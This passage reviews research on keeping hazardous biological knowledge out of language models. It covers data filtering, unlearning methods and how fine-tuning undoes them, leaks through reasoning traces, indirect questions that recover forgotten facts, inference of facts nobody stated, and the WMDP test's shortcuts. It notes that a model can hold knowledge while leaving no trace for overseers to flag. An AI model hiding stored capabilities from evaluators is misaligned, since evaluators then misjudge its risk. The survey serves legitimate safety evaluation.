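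O'Brien and colleagues found even clearer evidence with circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The protected model quickly regained its ability to answer the biology questions after further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles. These articles were not about the hazardous topics, so they probably did not teach the model the answers. The filtered models did not improve after the same training.

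Some researchers try to combine the durability of filtering with the convenience of later removal. They steer hazardous knowledge into a small part of the model during training, then delete that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that, unlike filtering, this gives a developer two models from one training run, and the developer can keep the complete one for trusted users. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves the knowledge into separate sub-networks, called experts. Without these experts, the models kept more than 91% of their original scores on three general tests. The losses were mainly in neighbouring subjects, so removing dangerous biology may also remove some ordinary biology.

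### Forgotten answers in the trace

A reasoning model can reveal a fact in its trace without giving it as the answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the unlearning method RMU to two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini read the traces the models wrote for questions from the WMDP test. A trace counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one. They also extended the method to scramble the model's activations on traces and train it to preserve its mathematical reasoning.

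| Model | Correct answers | Leaking traces | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| 8 billion, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| 8 billion, extended method | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| 14 billion, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% |
| 14 billion, extended method | 30.7% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

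After RMU, both models answered only slightly more questions correctly than the 25% expected from guessing, but between a fifth and a third of the traces still contained some of the knowledge. A developer who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that it was gone.

Many of these leaks, though, must have failed to lead the 14-billion-parameter model to the right answer. If every leaking trace had done so, and the model had guessed on the other questions, it would have scored about 0.312 + 0.688 × 0.25 = 48%, not 30.6%. Either the traces often revealed too little to settle the question, or the model did not follow them.

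The near-zero leakage of the extended method is also hard to interpret. When the researchers left out the part that preserves reasoning, the smaller model leaked just as rarely but solved none of the problems on the three reasoning tests. Low leakage can therefore come from a model that no longer reasons. The full method avoids this, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, so the model may still store facts that it has stopped writing down.

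Later work extends the goal of unlearning to the reasoning trace. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning in reasoning models as preventing the forgotten information from appearing in a trace or being reconstructed through one. *CiPO* (2026) has a judge model score each trace from 0 (no sign of the forgotten fact) to 1 (the fact is clearly present). This score measures whether the fact appears, but not whether the model recalled or derived it. If a model recalled the orchid's valley in one trace and worked it out from soil maps in another, both traces would score 1, although only the first would show that the unlearning failed.

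### Asking indirectly

A model may also fail a direct question about a forgotten fact but answer a question that depends on it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested this with six unlearning methods on three models. Instead of asking for Louis Joseph's country of citizenship, which is France, a question might ask on which continent he held citizenship. The researchers scored forgetting as

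1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives a score of 75%. With one method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required it to reason backwards from a false consequence.

Qian and colleagues conclude that simple tests can greatly overestimate forgetting. Their results support this for particular combinations of model and method, but indirect questions did not always reveal more knowledge than direct ones. In 108 comparisons between direct questions and six types of indirect question, forgetting scored lower on the indirect questions in 62 and higher in 45. Some indirect questions are also easier to guess. A model that has forgotten Louis Joseph's country could still guess "Europe" from his name.

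### Recovering a forgotten method

A developer may need to remove a method from a model, as well as facts. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 well-known algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* Taking one algorithm at a time, they trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to stop revealing it. They then gave the models programming problems that required that algorithm, and let them run code and revise failed attempts.

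Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms never reappeared in 128 attempts per model. One was Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which saves work by replacing one multiplication with extra additions. One model had been unable to find the idea behind Strassen's method, but it could still write a working program in 88% of attempts when given a step-by-step explanation.

Simpler algorithms often reappeared after unlearning. Kadane's algorithm finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about it when answering any test question, yet solved the programming problems in 96% of attempts. The model may have worked out the method again, since the idea is fairly simple, or it may have kept the method, since the unlearning used only questions about the algorithm, not problems that apply it.

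Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on how often the models could invent the algorithms from scratch, since leftover memory can only help. But unlearning also removed some general ability. The largest model's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68%, so it might have recovered more algorithms if it had lost only the target knowledge. These small models are also a poor guide to leading ones, which have since solved open problems in mathematics.

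A second experiment, which involved no unlearning, tested a retrieval cue directly by preventing four reasoning models from writing the algorithm's name. Average success fell by 23 percentage points, while scores on general reasoning tests stayed high. Success hardly changed for Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors, but it fell sharply for several harder algorithms. Blocking words may also have disrupted the traces in other ways, but the pattern suggests that writing a name helps a model recall the corresponding method. A model that fails without the name may therefore still have the method stored.

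### Inferring a fact that nobody stated

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper, states that a model cannot generate information absent from its pre-training without later instruction or added context. This is true of arbitrary facts, apart from lucky guesses. If no document names the botanist who found the orchid, the model cannot work out the name. But it can infer the valley from the soil and altitude, so removing every mention of the valley may not prevent the model from identifying it.

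Research on such inferences goes back to 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an early experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. But the training data had stated outright that Pangolin speaks German, so the model only had to act on that fact.

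Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, left the fact itself out. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, then asked what City 50337 was. If dᵢ is the stated distance to known city cᵢ, the answer is the place z for which

distance(z, cᵢ) ≈ dᵢ for every i

No single statement identifies the place, but together the statements point to Paris. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. They ran the experiment with five hidden cities and did not let the model write a trace. They also designed four other tasks.

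| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances to known cities | The hidden city | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | In 22 of 24 training runs, its probabilities showed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The formula | Stated most of the simple formulas but struggled with more complex ones |
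| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Did better than the baseline, but poorly overall |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. They infer that the model probably drew its conclusions during training, not when asked the question. If so, a model can compose a fact and store it before anyone uses the model. Someone checking the trace would then see only a direct answer, with no reasoning to flag.

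The experiments do not yet show a realistic danger. Each hidden city appeared in about 5,000 purpose-made training examples, whereas clues to a real secret would be rare and mixed with irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A hazardous fact that nobody had written down might have no familiar counterpart. The functions are a somewhat better comparison, because the model could also produce less familiar formulas, such as x + 883. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

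Later studies found that models draw broader conclusions from training, but mostly about how to behave. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes several of these studies. Models trained to write insecure code could describe their code as insecure without being told it was. A model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes evidence that models absorb more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. None of these studies tested whether a model could infer a missing technical fact.

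Models can also combine facts in a trace, as Chaudhry and colleagues found with pairs of newly learned facts. Today's leading models also solve research problems whose answers were in no training data, so we can infer little about their limits from those of GPT-3.5. But a hazardous fact may depend on laboratory results that reasoning cannot supply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

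Researchers could study this safely with a fact such as the orchid's valley. They would train one model on data that never mentions the valley, and a second on the same data with the clues also removed. If only the first model could name the valley, it would have composed the answer from the clues. Testing both models with and without reasoning traces would also show whether the inference happened during training or while the model was answering.

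### What a test of published facts measures

Developers need to know what a model can do before they choose a safeguard, and multiple-choice tests are an easy way to start. But the questions usually come from published work, so a model can answer them by recalling its training data. A high score shows that the model has stored the literature, or can at least recognize correct statements from it, but not that it could adapt a method or find out why an experiment failed. A model with a low score could still be harmful, because it might work out something the test doesn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio does not directly measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require using tools or interpreting images.

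The scores do not even measure recall cleanly. Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right, but always choosing the longest option gets 46%. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 50%, only slightly more. The researchers therefore made a harder version by removing every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Another of their experiments shows how scores can rise without new knowledge. They trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, hoping to make the models' ignorance last longer, but scores often went up. False texts should not teach correct facts, so they suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biology and better at using shortcuts in the test.

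Testing a model with its reasoning mode off can instead hide what the model has stored. Going by the results of Calderon and colleagues, a developer who tested GPT-5 without traces would miss about a quarter of the facts it could recall. The gap can be larger for methods than for facts. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 30% of the algorithm problems without hints, while a version that does not write long traces solved 7%. The two versions had different training, so the trace may not explain the whole difference.

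Anthropic reduced this risk in its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 by running the best-performing versions with and without extended thinking. It included versions without safety training, because a refusal can look like ignorance. The company based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any version achieved.

### Known and novel weapons in risk frameworks

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that define which model capabilities require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's earlier thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons depended on whom a model could help. The lower threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background. CBRN-4 covered models that could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

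Newer versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) put more weight on novelty. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the change was meant to track the threat more closely. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies, the old wording focused on help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new wording focuses on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher threshold, since a model could help an expert-backed team a great deal without replacing its best experts.

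OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates known threats from new ones. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. O'Brien and colleagues report that OpenAI treated the 2025 launch of ChatGPT Agent as "High" as a precaution.

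The distinction between known and novel weapons is similar to the one between recalled and derived answers, but not identical. Published descriptions of a known weapon may leave out steps that a model would have to work out. A model could also contribute to a novel weapon by recalling established methods that nobody had combined before. Testing whether a model knows published facts therefore gives incomplete evidence for either threshold, and especially weak evidence for novel weapons.

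An uplift trial measures the danger more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model, or with a newer model and an older one. In an expert trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants using the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but their plans still contained errors serious enough to make the plans fail. Anthropic decided the model had not reached the CBRN-4 threshold, but said the evidence was less clear than it would have liked, partly because it knew too little about who might misuse the model and what they would need.

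### Does the source of an answer matter?

One objection to all these distinctions is that the harm from a dangerous answer does not depend on where it came from. A poacher who learns the orchid's location can dig up the plant whether the model remembered the location or inferred it. Uplift trials and classifiers that block dangerous answers rightly treat both cases the same. On this view, developers should measure how much a model helps and leave questions about memory to researchers.

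The objection is right about how dangerous a model is, and a company should not rate a model as less risky because it "only" recalled an answer. But the source of the answer matters when choosing a safeguard. If the model read about the valley in three reports, removing them before training may solve the problem. Removing them won't help if the model inferred the valley from soil maps, and a developer who relies on the filter will wrongly believe the model is safer.

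A developer could look for the source of a model's dangerous knowledge by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on filtered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did to measure the effect of filtering.

| Ordinary model | Filtered twin | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a trace | Fails even with a trace | A stored fact |
| Answers only with a trace | Fails even with a trace | A stored fact that is hard to recall |
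| Answers with a trace | Also answers with a trace | Inference from the remaining data, or a document that the filter missed |

The comparison is not conclusive, because a filter may also remove facts the ordinary model used in an inference. Training a twin of a leading model would also be very expensive, though a developer could begin with smaller models.

For models that a company runs itself, Anthropic's current approach does not depend on where the dangerous knowledge came from. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections when a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, access controls and security controls. A classifier can block a composed answer as well as a recalled one if it detects the danger. Detection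 may be harder for a new idea, which resembles none of the examples in the classifier's training data.

Filtering can still support these checks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave certain information out of a model's training data and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. The model could then use the relevant papers to help a vaccine researcher, while other users would have a model that had never been trained on them.

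The choice is harder when a company plans to publish a model's weights. It can filter hazardous facts from the training data, and the evidence so far suggests that this lasts longer than removing them after training. But if the model could compose those facts from ordinary science, the company would have to either filter some of that science too, making the model less useful to biologists and doctors, or keep the weights private.
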